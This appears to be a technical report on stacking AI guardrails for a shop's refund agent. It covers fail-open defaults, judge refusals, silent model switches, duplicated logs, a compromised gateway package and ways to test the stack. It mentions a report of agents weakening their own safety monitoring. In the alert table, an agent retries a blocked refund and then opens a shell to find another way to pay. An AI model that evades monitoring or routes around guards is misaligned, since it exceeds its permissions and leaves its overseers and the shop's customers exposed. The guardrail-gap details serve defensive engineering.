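| A check in OpenAI's library raises an error | Open | A result with "tripwire_triggered" set to false |

Google uses opposite defaults for the same filter, Model Armor, in two of its products. Google Cloud says that on Agent Platform, blocking mode still reports permission and quota problems as errors, and that the default quota is 1,200 queries a minute per project. Heavy use might therefore block traffic that would get through during an outage. A request that names a Model Armor template also switches off the platform's own safety filters, so if Model Armor is unreachable, neither may check the request.

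Fiddler's two defaults differ because different companies' software handles each failure. LiteLLM detects when it can't reach Fiddler's server. But when a check times out inside Fiddler, the server still returns a normal result, so LiteLLM can't detect the timeout. Fiddler keeps this default for backward compatibility but recommends failing closed where security matters.

OpenAI calls its stricter option "fail-secure" and its default "fail-safe", which means that the request continues. A buyer could easily take "fail-safe" to mean that the protection stays on.

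The shop's harness can detect a skipped Microsoft check only by looking for the error object, because the answer otherwise looks normal. For Agent Platform, Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a successful answer without a block signal doesn't prove that screening ran, and recommends using logs to count skipped checks separately. The library described in Mend's *Error handling* also continues after an error by default, but it marks the result "execution_failed".

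API7's *Guardrail Behavior* describes a gateway, AISIX, that returns a separate error code, "guardrail_unavailable", when it refuses content because it couldn't check it. The distinction also matters to customers, who should not be put on a fraud list because a server was down.

### What 99.9% availability adds up to

Suppose the shop's stack has five services in series, each available 99.9% of the time, and their outages are unrelated. All five are up 0.999⁵ = 99.5% of the time, so at least one is down for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. The agent is down for those hours if all five services fail closed, and runs with at least one layer missing if they all fail open. If three fail closed and two fail open, the agent is down for about 2.2 hours and runs for another 1.4 with at least one layer missing.

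In 3.6 hours, the shop receives about 50 of its 10,000 monthly refund requests. If one request in 200 is fraudulent, one would arrive during an outage about every four months, and the other four layers might still catch it. Failing open therefore seems reasonable for questions about opening hours. Refunds can usually wait, so the shop could fail closed without losing requests by holding them and retrying the check later.

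Outages are often related, because several layers may run in the same cloud region or rent models from the same provider. In the extreme case, all five services go down together for the same 43 minutes each month. This cuts the downtime of a stack that fails closed from 3.6 hours to 43 minutes. But a stack that fails open has no working layers for those 43 minutes, whereas with unrelated outages, any two layers would be down together for only about 26 seconds a month.

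If the agent's own model is in the same outage, the agent stops too and little can go wrong. The dangerous case is an outage that takes down the guardrails but leaves the model and the payment service running. This could happen to a shop that runs its agent's model on its own servers and rents all its filters from one cloud.

Published availability figures may also leave out some interruptions that users notice. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*, blocked queries don't count as violations of the service agreement, whether the filter fails open or closed.

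### Layers that are missing while every service is up

A configuration mistake can disable a guardrail for months without causing an outage. OpenAI says its library continues by default after errors such as an invalid model name. A typo in that name could therefore turn off a check for every request.

Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept but ignore one of the settings that make a failed check stop the request. In AISIX, an administrator attaches each guardrail to a target such as a model, a team or an API key. Deleting an API key also deletes the attachment. If a guardrail has no attachments, it applies to nothing, and the gateway logs one warning.

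A few of Google Cloud's MCP servers can skip Model Armor when it isn't available in the jurisdiction the request comes from. They write no error or log when this happens.

The shop can find many of these gaps by comparing the number of prompts the agent handled with the number the filter screened. In Gemini Enterprise, administrators can turn on audit logs that list screened prompts and answers without recording their text. If the agent handled 10,000 prompts and the log lists 9,950 of them, 50 went unchecked. The shop could also send a harmless test message every hour, by the same route as real traffic, and check that the filter blocks it.

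### Delay and time limits

When checks run in series, the total delay is the sum of their delays. When they run in parallel, it is the delay of the slowest check. Five checks that take 0.3 seconds each add 1.5 seconds to a step in series and 0.3 seconds in parallel. Over a 40-step task, they add 60 seconds in series and 12 seconds in parallel.

When checks run in parallel, the shop pays for all five even if the first would have blocked the request. Fiddler can run its check during the model call and hold the answer until the check finishes, which hides most of the delay. But the model has already received the input by then, so the filter can no longer redact it. OpenAI's library therefore runs masking before the model call, and its parallel stage suits checks that only allow or block.

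Running checks in parallel doesn't make any of them less likely to time out. If each check exceeds its limit once in 1,000 times, and five layers check each of a task's 40 actions, 18% of tasks (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) will have at least one time-out. Depending on the settings, these tasks either stop or continue with an unchecked action. A longer limit reduces time-outs but makes each one last longer. With limits of 12 seconds, five unresponsive layers in series would delay a step by a minute.

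Guardrails probably time out more often on long attachments, which take longer to check. A guardrail that fails open is therefore most likely to skip the documents with the most text to hide something in.

### Judges that refuse or are blocked

A judge has to read dangerous material to assess it, and that material can trigger the moderation filter on the judge's underlying model or lead the model itself to refuse. Either way, the judge returns no verdict on the kind of message the shop bought it to assess. If the harness fails open, the most alarming messages may be the ones that go through unchecked. If it fails closed, the customer who pasted in a fraudster's eleven threats is refused because of a filter the shop may not know about.

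A platform filter blocked every response in four batches of ten, so Yang lost 40 of Claude Haiku's verdicts on the RedCode-Exec command-line snippets, or 6.7% of the set. Yang notes that the missing cases are not random. A single snippet may have been enough to block a whole batch, so not all 40 necessarily triggered the filter. A company that sends cases to a judge in batches to save money could lose verdicts on harmless cases in the same way.

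Alotaibi and Ahmed had a similar problem with the language model that graded the answers in their tests, which declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers (3%). A second model, from another developer, graded all 240 and judged 167 of them harmful. Counting the ungraded answers as safe would have understated the attacks' success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

Of the 240 refusals, 197 came from the main adaptive attack. The second grader judged 77% of those 197 answers harmful, compared with about 73% of all answers under that attack, excluding the tests with the guard model. The grader therefore declined mostly where harm was common, but if we already know which attack an answer came from, a refusal adds little evidence that the answer is harmful. A person who labelled the same 197 answers agreed with the second grader on 77% of them.

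A platform filter caused the failed judgments in Yang's study, while in Alotaibi and Ahmed's the grader itself refused. Neither study isolated the wording that triggered the failures. Both used unusually dangerous material, so their failure rates of 6.7% and 3% are poor estimates of how often judgments would fail on a shop's daily email.

Some guardrail failures are unrelated to how dangerous an action is. When Yang gave Claude Sonnet 100 actions one at a time, two calls failed twice because the model repeated an example identifier from the instructions. A harness has to treat an unusable reply as a missing verdict, not as permission.

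When its judge refuses a case, the shop could send it to an employee or to a second judge from another provider. The second grader handled all 240 answers, which suggests that a backup judge can help, but a backup that uses the same model would probably refuse the same cases.

### Silent changes of model version

The judge that answers may also differ from the one the shop chose. Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had meant for Opus 5. Twelve of the 50 followed a refusal that appeared in the transcript, and two showed a change of version without a refusal. The other 36 switches were recorded only in the log.

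The switches were spread unevenly across the sets. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud set, 50% in the set that the rules' developers wrote later, and 32% in the set they used for tuning. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show what caused the switches, and Yang makes no claim about the cause. Anthropic's documented fallback after a refusal could fit the twelve batches, but there is no direct evidence that it explains the 36.

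Yang planned to base the main analysis on whichever version answered most batches. That would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions with a verdict from every layer, so Yang kept all the batches and also reported results by version. The rule layer's misses showed little association with either version's misses. A company running a live judge has more reason to worry about which version answers, because two versions can have very different miss rates, as Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 did in Yang's tests.

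A model name in a configuration file may not identify a version. Yang requested "deepseek-chat", and "deepseek-v4-flash" answered all 1,638 requests. The miss rate was near 8%, as in an older set of DeepSeek verdicts, but the false alarm rate fell from 8.5% to 3.3%. The prompt had also changed, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

Yang recommends recording the name of the model that answers each call. The shop could also request a dated version where the supplier offers one, and raise an alert whenever the name of the model that answered differs from the one requested.

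### Rules that lack a fact

A rule layer doesn't refuse or change models, but it may lack a fact it needs. The form of the rule then determines whether it fails open or closed. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into rules and checks each tool call against them. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until some condition holds. If the fact is missing, the condition doesn't hold, so the prohibition allows the call and the precondition blocks it.

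The shop could write its rule against double refunds in either form:

- **Prohibition:** block a refund if the order record shows an earlier refund.
- **Precondition:** block a refund until the order record shows that there was no earlier refund.

The two rules give the same results while the order database works. If the database times out, the prohibition lets the refund through and the precondition stops it. The gateway still returns a verdict in both cases, so under the prohibition it logs an ordinary ALLOW. Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

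A rule can also depend on a fact it never receives. In a test with a workplace chat agent, one rule checked an argument that the agent's tools didn't have, so it never fired. Replacing the rule's condition with a broader one reduced the attacks that took effect from 15 of 105 to none, but it also blocked much of the agent's legitimate work, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

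A guardrail can block tools permanently if its precondition can never be met. In one case, a language model translated a policy requiring customers to log in first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. The system of Yu and colleagues finds such rules before they run by checking whether a rule blocks a tool that it depends on.

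### Settings the agent can change

ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had found agents weakening their own safety monitoring, which is a good reason to keep a layer's settings out of the agent's reach. If the refund agent has a shell on the machine that stores the gateway's configuration, it could make a layer fail open by changing one word. The shop should keep that file on another machine, under an account the agent can't use, and have someone other than the agent approve every change.

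## Duplicated logs, repeated alerts and the exposure each supplier adds

The shop needs logs to notice that a layer has stopped working or that an agent has changed its settings. But each layer keeps its own logs, and many layers store the full text of what they checked. One email about a broken grinder, including the sender's home address, can end up in the systems of four or five companies.

### Counting the copies of one email

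Suppose the shop rents its model from OpenAI, reaches it through Cloudflare's AI Gateway, and runs a harness built with OpenAI's kit. A third-party filter screens each step, and a monitoring package records the agent's work. The agent calls the model three times, first to request the order record, then to propose the refund, and finally to write the reply. The harness sends the customer's email with every call.

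Five stores may then each hold the email three times:

- **Abuse-monitoring logs.** OpenAI generates these for all use of its API by default, and they can include prompts and responses.
- **Stored responses.** OpenAI also keeps data from its Responses API, the interface many agents use.
- **The trace.** This is a step-by-step record of the agent's run. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes one that is on by default for new agent sessions and includes each step's inputs and outputs.
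- **Gateway logs.** Cloudflare stores the full request and response by default, according to Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026).
- **The monitor's records.** One package for agents built with OpenAI's kit, *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, logs prompts and answers unless the customer turns this off.

That makes up to 15 copies, or 18 if the filter's supplier keeps what it screens. Some of the duplication is easy to avoid. The setup example for Agnost, a monitoring service, includes a line that turns off OpenAI's own trace collection. Without that line, both companies would receive data from the same run.

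Default retention periods vary widely, even between gateways. MintMCP's *Data Retention and Permissions* describes a gateway that keeps whole conversations for a week, while Pangolin's *Session Logs* describes one that keeps none until the customer sets a retention period.

| Product | What it stores by default | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI abuse-monitoring logs | Can include prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
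| OpenAI Responses API | Response data | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | No customer content | Not applicable |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Full requests and responses, with metadata | Until the customer deletes them |
| MintMCP gateway | Full conversation and response, with metadata | 7 days |
| Pangolin gateway | No transcripts | Not applicable |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that only classifies content, shows that a filter can work without keeping what it reads.

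Who can read these copies also varies by supplier. MintMCP has one permission for viewing one's own logs and another for viewing everyone's. OpenAI offers some approved customers terms under which its staff don't review stored content unless the law requires it, so a shop on the standard terms shouldn't assume that only software will read its customers' emails.

### Redaction that comes too late

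Suppose the shop puts a redaction filter between the gateway and the model to keep the address from OpenAI, replacing 14 Mill Lane with [ADDRESS]. The six copies in OpenAI's abuse logs and stored responses no longer contain the address. The nine copies in the trace, the gateway logs and the monitor's records still do, because the email reached those stores before the filter changed it. The trace also goes to OpenAI's dashboard, so OpenAI receives the address anyway.

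Redacting the email address inside the harness, before anything else records it, would keep it out of all 15 copies. The fraud screen would then need each address replaced with a consistent code.

A setting that limits what one log stores may not limit what is exported elsewhere. Cloudflare's customers can tell the gateway to store only metadata for a particular request, such as its cost and duration. But Cloudflare warns that its per-request logging settings don't affect Logpush, which exports logs to another system. An employee could keep a sensitive email out of the gateway's logs while Logpush still exported a full copy.

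OpenAI's kit has a setting that leaves sensitive data out of traces. In 2025, a user reported that it didn't apply to agents used as tools (panilya, *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools*). Newer versions may behave differently. The shop can check its own version by sending a test email with an invented address and searching every log for that address.

### What data-protection law requires

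The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers logs as well as customer databases. It requires a company to limit personal data to what it needs for its purpose, and to keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The shop could probably justify keeping one full record of a disputed refund, but fifteen would be harder to justify.

Customers can also ask a company to erase their data. The company normally has a month to respond. It must also tell others who received the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Exceptions cover cases such as legal claims and records that another law requires, so a shop can usually keep its accounts.

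If the customer at 14 Mill Lane makes such a request, the shop has to know where all the copies are. OpenAI's abuse logs would normally expire within about a month. Cloudflare's copies would remain until someone deleted them, and the shop would have to delete any exported copies separately. A shorter retention period may not cover everything a product has stored. On Pangolin, for example, changing the retention period for transcripts doesn't delete the separate usage data.

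Keeping too few records also causes trouble. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes automated safety checks in which OpenAI's staff receive no customer content, even when the checks flag it. Customers investigate the resulting alerts using their own records. A shop that kept none would learn that something was wrong with one of its requests but couldn't find out what.

A reasonable compromise is to keep one full copy in a store the shop controls, with limited read access and a fixed deletion date, and only metadata everywhere else. The drawback is that this store holds the only complete record, which an attacker could tamper with or an employee could delete by mistake.

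### Many records but no usable account

An engineer with five logs may still be unable to explain a single refund. The filter may identify the refund by conversation, the framework guard by run and the gateway by request. One log may use local time and another Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). DZone gives the example of an engineer who spends eight minutes working out whether two records are in a different order or just in different time zones.

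Missing records are also ambiguous. If the framework guard rejects a refund, the gateway has no record of it because the call never arrived. The gateway's log would look the same if the call had bypassed the gateway or if logging had broken. OpenTelemetry (2026) makes the same point about dashboards: an empty one can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Cloudflare states that its gateway stops saving new logs once storage is full, and that customers have to delete old ones to make room. A shop that never checked its storage could have months-old logs but no record of a recent incident.

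The table shows five alerts that reach the shop within 13 seconds. The shop runs a package that logs prompts and answers, and a process monitor like Tetragon, which records programs and connections but not messages. Local time is four hours behind UTC. The last column shows what an investigator would eventually find out, which none of the alerts contains.

| Alert | Layer | Recorded time | Identifier | Verdict | What happened |
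|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third-party filter, set only to log | 14:02:07 local | Conversation c-81 | flagged: true | A customer demands $1,800 for a $180 grinder |
| 2 | Framework guard | 14:02:09 local | Run 4417 | reject | The agent tries to refund $1,800 |
| 3 | Framework guard | 14:02:13 local | Run 4417 | reject | The agent tries again |
| 4 | Process monitor | 18:02:20 UTC | Process 2290 | high severity | The agent opens a shell to look for another way to pay |
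| 5 | Gateway | 18:02:15 UTC | Request 7f3a | DENY | Another customer's honest $640 refund exceeds the limit |

Alerts 1 to 4 describe one incident and alert 5 describes another. Counting alerts gives five incidents. Grouping them by identifier gives four, because only alerts 2 and 3 share an identifier. Grouping them by time gives one, which could put the customer with the $640 refund under suspicion for someone else's demand.

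Alert 4 is the most serious because the agent could use the shell to bypass the refund tool's guard. An employee who has just closed three alerts about the same demand might dismiss it as another duplicate. Automatic deduplication could also delete it, so it is safer to group related alerts and keep each one visible.

Security teams call it "alert fatigue" when people receive so many unimportant alerts that they start to ignore them or close them without looking properly. Duplicates make this worse. In the earlier example of five vetoing layers, the stack stopped up to 1,005 refund requests a month, about 95% of them honest. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 50 hours. If each request produced four separate alerts, staff would have 4,020 alerts and 201 hours of work, with the same amount of fraud to find.

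Nobody seems to have measured how many duplicate alerts real guardrail stacks produce, or how often staff miss something because of them. Engineers who run ordinary software report a similar problem with logs. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The Signal in the Storm* (2025) argues that collecting more data often creates an illusion of control while teams still struggle to work out what broke.

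### Shared formats for traces

The shop could connect most of these alerts by giving each customer request an identifier and passing it to every layer except the process monitor. Alerts 1 to 3 would then share an identifier, and alert 5 would have a different one. Someone would still have to match alert 4, which comes from the process monitor, by process and time.

OpenTelemetry, an open project that many monitoring products support, provides a common format for this. It records a task as a trace made up of spans, one for each step. Its conventions for generative AI standardise the names of the fields that record details such as the model, the token count and the tool that ran. They also describe how to carry a trace across an MCP connection to a tool server.

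Microsoft has extended the idea to guardrails. Its OpenTelemetry package has a span for a guardrail's evaluation. Microsoft recommends attaching this span to the model call or tool call that the guardrail protects, and one call can have several such spans. If all the shop's layers did this, a developer could open one refund and read every verdict in order.

The conventions are unfinished, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists their status as "Development". The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). That repository had no official release as of August 21, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), written for the gateway company TrueFoundry.

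OpenTelemetry also asks existing tools not to switch to newer conventions by default, so that an update doesn't break their users' dashboards. As a result, two well-maintained tools may use different names for the same field until someone changes a setting.

*OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) reviewed tools that produce these traces and found large differences between them. Some replaced the standard names with their own, and one sent numbers as text. When names don't match, a dashboard may show zero without reporting an error, so a chart of blocked refunds could read zero only because the gateway uses a different name for "blocked". Groves also warns that one layer that doesn't follow the conventions can break the whole trace, and that adding a monitoring package to a framework with built-in tracing can record every step twice.

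The ranking of tools is by Groves, who works for Datadog, a monitoring company. But a talk listed by Open Source Summit Europe (2026) in October also described the area as still fragmented, with incompatible names for the same things. There has been progress since Groves's review in May. Dynatrace Community reports that in June the company behind OpenInference, one of the rival naming schemes, donated it to OpenTelemetry.

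A common format doesn't reduce the number of copies either. Wang notes that the conventions make recording full inputs and outputs optional, but the monitoring package in the shop's example uses OpenTelemetry and logs them by default. The shop has to check what each tool sends, not just whether it supports the standard.

### Checking whether a logged refusal held

Even a complete trace contains only what each layer reported about itself. guardscope, the tool that Toyoda and colleagues built to measure which actions a control checks, therefore treats these decision records as claims. It sends an identifier with each request, in the headers or a metadata field. The control can't look up the identifier in its configuration, so it has to copy it from the request into its record. guardscope can detect a record that contains an invented identifier.

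If the kernel's records contradict a logged refusal, guardscope reports that the refusal didn't hold. It also reports events of an inspected kind that have no matching record as findings. When a supplier uses its own log format, guardscope translates each record and keeps a pointer to the original line. Without the kernel sensor, guardscope still runs but labels all its results "self-reported" and unverified.

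This works well in a test because the researchers know which 15 actions the script will perform. Logs from a live system are harder to reconcile because kernel records don't show which tool call caused an event.

The payment service's ledger gives the shop a better independent record of refunds. Every payment in the ledger should match an ALLOW in the gateway's log, and no refused request should have a payment. The repeated $180 refunds in the earlier example would fail this comparison because the background script paid them without going through the gateway. The comparison finds such payments only after the money has gone, so the shop should run it at least daily.

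### Security products that weakened what they inspected

Every layer also gives an attacker another target. A supplier may run code beside the agent, hold credentials for other services and keep a copy of the customers' messages. The best measurements of this kind of added risk come from products that inspect encrypted web traffic.

A browser normally makes an encrypted connection directly to a website and checks the site's certificate to confirm its identity. An inspection product intercepts that connection, reads the contents, and opens a second connection to the website. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, points out that the browser can then verify only its connection to the product. It has to trust the product to check the website properly.

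Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured how far that trust was justified. Each browser sets up encrypted connections in a characteristic way, so a website can detect interception when a connection is labelled as Firefox but isn't set up the way Firefox would do it. The researchers applied this test to nearly eight billion connections at three services and graded the security of each intercepted connection against what the browser would have provided by itself.

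| Service | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular online shops | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare (US connections) | 10.9% | 54% |

Durumeric and colleagues also tested the products directly. With default settings, 11 of 12 corporate network products exposed connections to known attacks, and five introduced severe flaws, such as failing to check certificates correctly. Of 20 products that run on the user's computer, 18 reduced security. Some suppliers made serious mistakes in parts of the encryption software they wrote themselves, while others shipped encryption software that was years out of date. Interception improved security for some older browsers, but these gains were modest compared with the damage.

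An AI gateway is in a similar position: the harness connects to the gateway, and the gateway connects to the model. The numbers don't carry over, because these products dated from early 2016 and AI gateways use different software. The harness is also usually set up to connect to the gateway itself, so the gateway doesn't have to imitate the model's server. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI gateways, but the older study does show that a product can do its advertised inspection and still weaken the connection.

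### A compromised gateway package

LiteLLM, the open-source gateway whose fallback settings came up earlier, was compromised in March 2026, when an attacker published two malicious releases on PyPI, the main download site for Python packages. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the malicious code ran when a program loaded any part of the package. It searched the computer for secrets such as private login keys and sent them to a remote server. Willison (2026) lists database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets among the targets.

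The attack apparently began with another security product. LiteLLM's build process used Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that attackers had already compromised. OSV attributes the exposed credential to this earlier attack, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes the link only as suspected. The update also says that a maintainer's account had probably been compromised and that the company had found no malicious code in its main codebase.

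Heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the packages were available for a little over five hours. The gateway had around 3.4 million downloads a day, which at an even rate is about 760,000 in that time. Many of those would have been older versions, so this isn't an estimate of the number of victims.

If the shop had installed one of these releases on the agent's machine, the attacker might have obtained the payment key without sending the agent a message. The other layers could all have worked perfectly without stopping the theft, because it required no model call or tool call.

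Logging software can have serious flaws too. Datadog's *OTel News* (2026) reports that the OpenTelemetry Collector, which receives and forwards logs and traces, got a critical security fix for one of its login extensions in April 2026. A collector can hold copies of data from every layer, so a break-in there could expose more than a break-in at any single guardrail.

These cases show that the risk is real, but its frequency is unclear because nobody seems to have counted compromises across guardrail, gateway and logging products. A dangerous request has to get past every layer, but an attacker who wants the shop's data may need to break into only one supplier. If each of five suppliers had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches were unrelated, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Suppliers that share a component, as LiteLLM and other projects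 shared Trivy, could also fail together.

The shop can limit what a breach would expose by running each purchased guardrail in a separate process without access to the payment key, issuing each supplier its own credentials, and sending only the fields that a check needs. It can also wait a few days before installing new releases, which would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM packages. But waiting also delays urgent fixes, so someone has to read the security notices from all five suppliers and decide which updates to install immediately.

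## How false confidence arises and how to test the assembled stack

With five suppliers under contract, the shop will probably feel well protected, and it will have the suppliers' accuracy scores and each layer's count of blocked requests to support that feeling. But each of these numbers measures only one layer. A layer can score well and block many requests without stopping anything that the other layers would have let through.

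### What an added layer catches

Yang measured what a layer adds to a stack that already exists. Four judges can form four different stacks of three. For each stack, Yang took the dangerous actions that all three judges had missed and counted how many of them one more layer caught. Under strict scoring, where sending an action to a person counts as a miss, the four stacks missed 98 actions in total. (An action counts once for each stack that missed it.)

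| Added layer | Miss rate on its own | Catches among the 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer caught almost four times as many of the actions that mattered as the fourth judge did, and in one of the four stacks the fourth judge caught nothing. A buyer who compared their miss rates would have rated the two equal.

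The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses from 78 to 62, which a supplier could fairly advertise as a 20% improvement. They caught 17 more dangerous actions but downgraded one from "block" to "review". Fifteen of the 17 were cloud actions that all four judges had already caught, and none of the three-judge stacks had missed the other two, so the extra rules made no difference to any of these stacks.

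That zero is weaker evidence against the new rules than it looks, because the original rules had already caught all but 12 of the 98 and left little for the new ones to catch. In a stack without judges, the same cloud rules would have caught all 17. Yang also warns against concluding from one set of rules that extra rules always duplicate the judges.

The rule layer's lead over a fourth judge also varies. With an older collection of verdicts from the Claude judges, the rule layer caught 68 and the fourth judge caught 21 under strict scoring. When "review" counted as a catch, the rule layer caught 20 and the fourth judge caught 22.

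### Blocks that prevent nothing

A high block count can also mislead. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the middle-layer probe on Llama 2 blocked 514 of 800 harmful messages (64%), but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the results were almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965). The unusual-text check blocked only 295 messages, but many of those would have succeeded, and the correlation with the no-safeguard results was 0.520.

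The shop could have the same problem. Suppose its content filter blocks 400 refund requests a month, and 390 of them contain order numbers that don't exist. The framework guard would have rejected those 390 anyway, so the filter prevents at most ten bad refunds a month, even if its dashboard shows 400 blocks.

A low count can also mislead, because the last check in a series receives only what the others have let through. A check on the payment server might refuse two requests a year and still be the most valuable layer in the stack, if nothing else would have stopped those two. To find out how much a layer contributes, the shop has to compare the results with it on and off.

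### Why people relax when another check exists

Misleading numbers do the most harm when they change people's behaviour. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the plants less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints passages in which Sagan describes three ways this can happen.

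An added part can destroy the others. Sagan illustrates this with jet engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures also disable every other engine, as a fire might. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 100, which is far worse than any real engine. A plane that can fly on one engine then crashes on 1% of flights if it has one engine, 0.8% if it has two and 1.2% if it has three. The compromised LiteLLM package was this kind of failure, because it was part of the stack and could have given an attacker everything on the machine.

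Sagan's second mechanism is "social shirking", in which people do less because they believe that others will do the work. Engineers often overlook it because redundant pumps, unlike human guards, don't know about each other. Guardrails don't either, so a filter runs the same checks whether or not a gateway comes after it. But a developer who knows about the gateway may write a looser framework guard, and an employee may approve a refund because four layers have already passed it.

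The third is overcompensation, which means using up the extra safety by taking extra risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stop the first ring from sealing. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer initially supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, which the cold also weakened.

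Other accounts of *Challenger* put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's engineering culture, so this is one interpretation of a complicated decision. A manager at the shop might make the equivalent mistake by raising the refund limit from $500 to $2,000 because five layers check every refund, although none of them can verify that the shop owes the money.

#### Layers that weaken other layers

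Security managers have seen similar effects. In ASIS's *Lessons for Layering* (2010), Roger Johnston of Argonne National Laboratory describes a trucking company whose drivers worried less about guarding their trucks after it fitted GPS trackers. One left the keys in the ignition. A manufacturer added a second anti-counterfeiting tag to its product, and confused retailers stopped checking either tag. Another company moved a key from its guard to a new cabinet that was easy to break open, so the extra layer weakened the lock it was supposed to protect.

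Wolff (2016) makes the same argument about computers in *Perverse Effects in Defense of Computer Systems*. Wolff blames advocacy of defence in depth for encouraging the belief that more controls are better, with too little attention to how a new control affects the existing ones. The redaction filter that hides addresses from the fraud screen is a good example. But Johnston's evidence is anecdotal, and neither Johnston nor Wolff says how often an extra layer does more harm than good.

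#### Evidence from experiments and from AI users

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people relax when a machine has checked first. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked defects. The robot made no mistakes in the first three rounds, then missed five defects in the fourth. The students who checked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2.

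Each robot-and-student team therefore missed about 1.7 of the five defects, twice the 0.8 expected from the solo results. The second check was still worth having, since the robot alone would have missed all five. Both groups examined almost the whole of each board and reported similarly high effort, so managers might not be able to tell from a log of time spent per case that reviewers had stopped paying full attention.

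This was a small study of students, and the robot's marks might have distracted them. The effect also seems to depend on how reliable the first checker is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier work in which people didn't reduce their effort when checking after a moderately reliable partner, and sometimes worked harder after a poor one. An excellent guardrail may therefore make human reviewers less careful than a mediocre one would.

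Evidence from people who use AI agents is less direct. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Code review can't make up for this, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions this way, so awareness of the danger evidently isn't enough to prevent it. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports and had no question about whether they were counting on another check.

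Repeated approval requests can also wear people out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both regard this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve more actions but interrupt their agents more often, which looks more like a change in how they supervise than a loss of interest. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that when reviewers tire, sending them every risky action can be less safe than sending only some.

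The closest thing to direct evidence of false reassurance is *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a tool that flags risks in chatbot answers. One user felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged." But overall, users became more sceptical of individual answers, and their general trust in chatbots didn't change. Nobody seems to have tested whether a company supervises its agent less carefully after adding guardrails.

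#### How far the comparison with guards goes

Even for guards, the size of the effect is uncertain. Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that no public data existed on how much guards relax as their number grows. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn kept the 75% but assumed that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. If the guards act independently, six of them are about 91% effective as a group.

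Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two. The third, overcompensation, didn't make security worse by itself. But a simulation built on Sagan's hypotheses can only show that they are consistent with each other, not that real guards behave this way.

The comparison is therefore a reason for the shop to watch its staff and managers, but not a way to estimate how much attention the shop will lose. Bunn's answer was to stop reasoning from first principles and use realistic exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a nuclear plant, which is much harder to test than a guardrail stack.

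### A test of the assembled stack

The shop can run the following test on a copy of its system, with invented customers and a payment account that holds no real money.

1. Define what counts as stopped. For refunds, the simplest definition is that no money left the account. A block that arrives after the payment is then a miss, and "review" counts as a stop only if a person examines the case before anything happens. The shop should write this down, along with the miss rate it will accept, before it has any results. Yang had to withdraw seven conclusions that looked sound at first but failed later checks.

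2. List the action paths, and write at least one harmful case for each. The list should include the shell, background jobs and direct connections to the payment service. If a path crosses no layer at all, it needs repair more than measurement.

3. Run labelled harmful and legitimate cases through every layer, without stopping at the first block. In normal use, a blocked request never reaches the later layers, so their logs can't show whether they would have caught it. The shop needs a table with every layer's verdict on every case.

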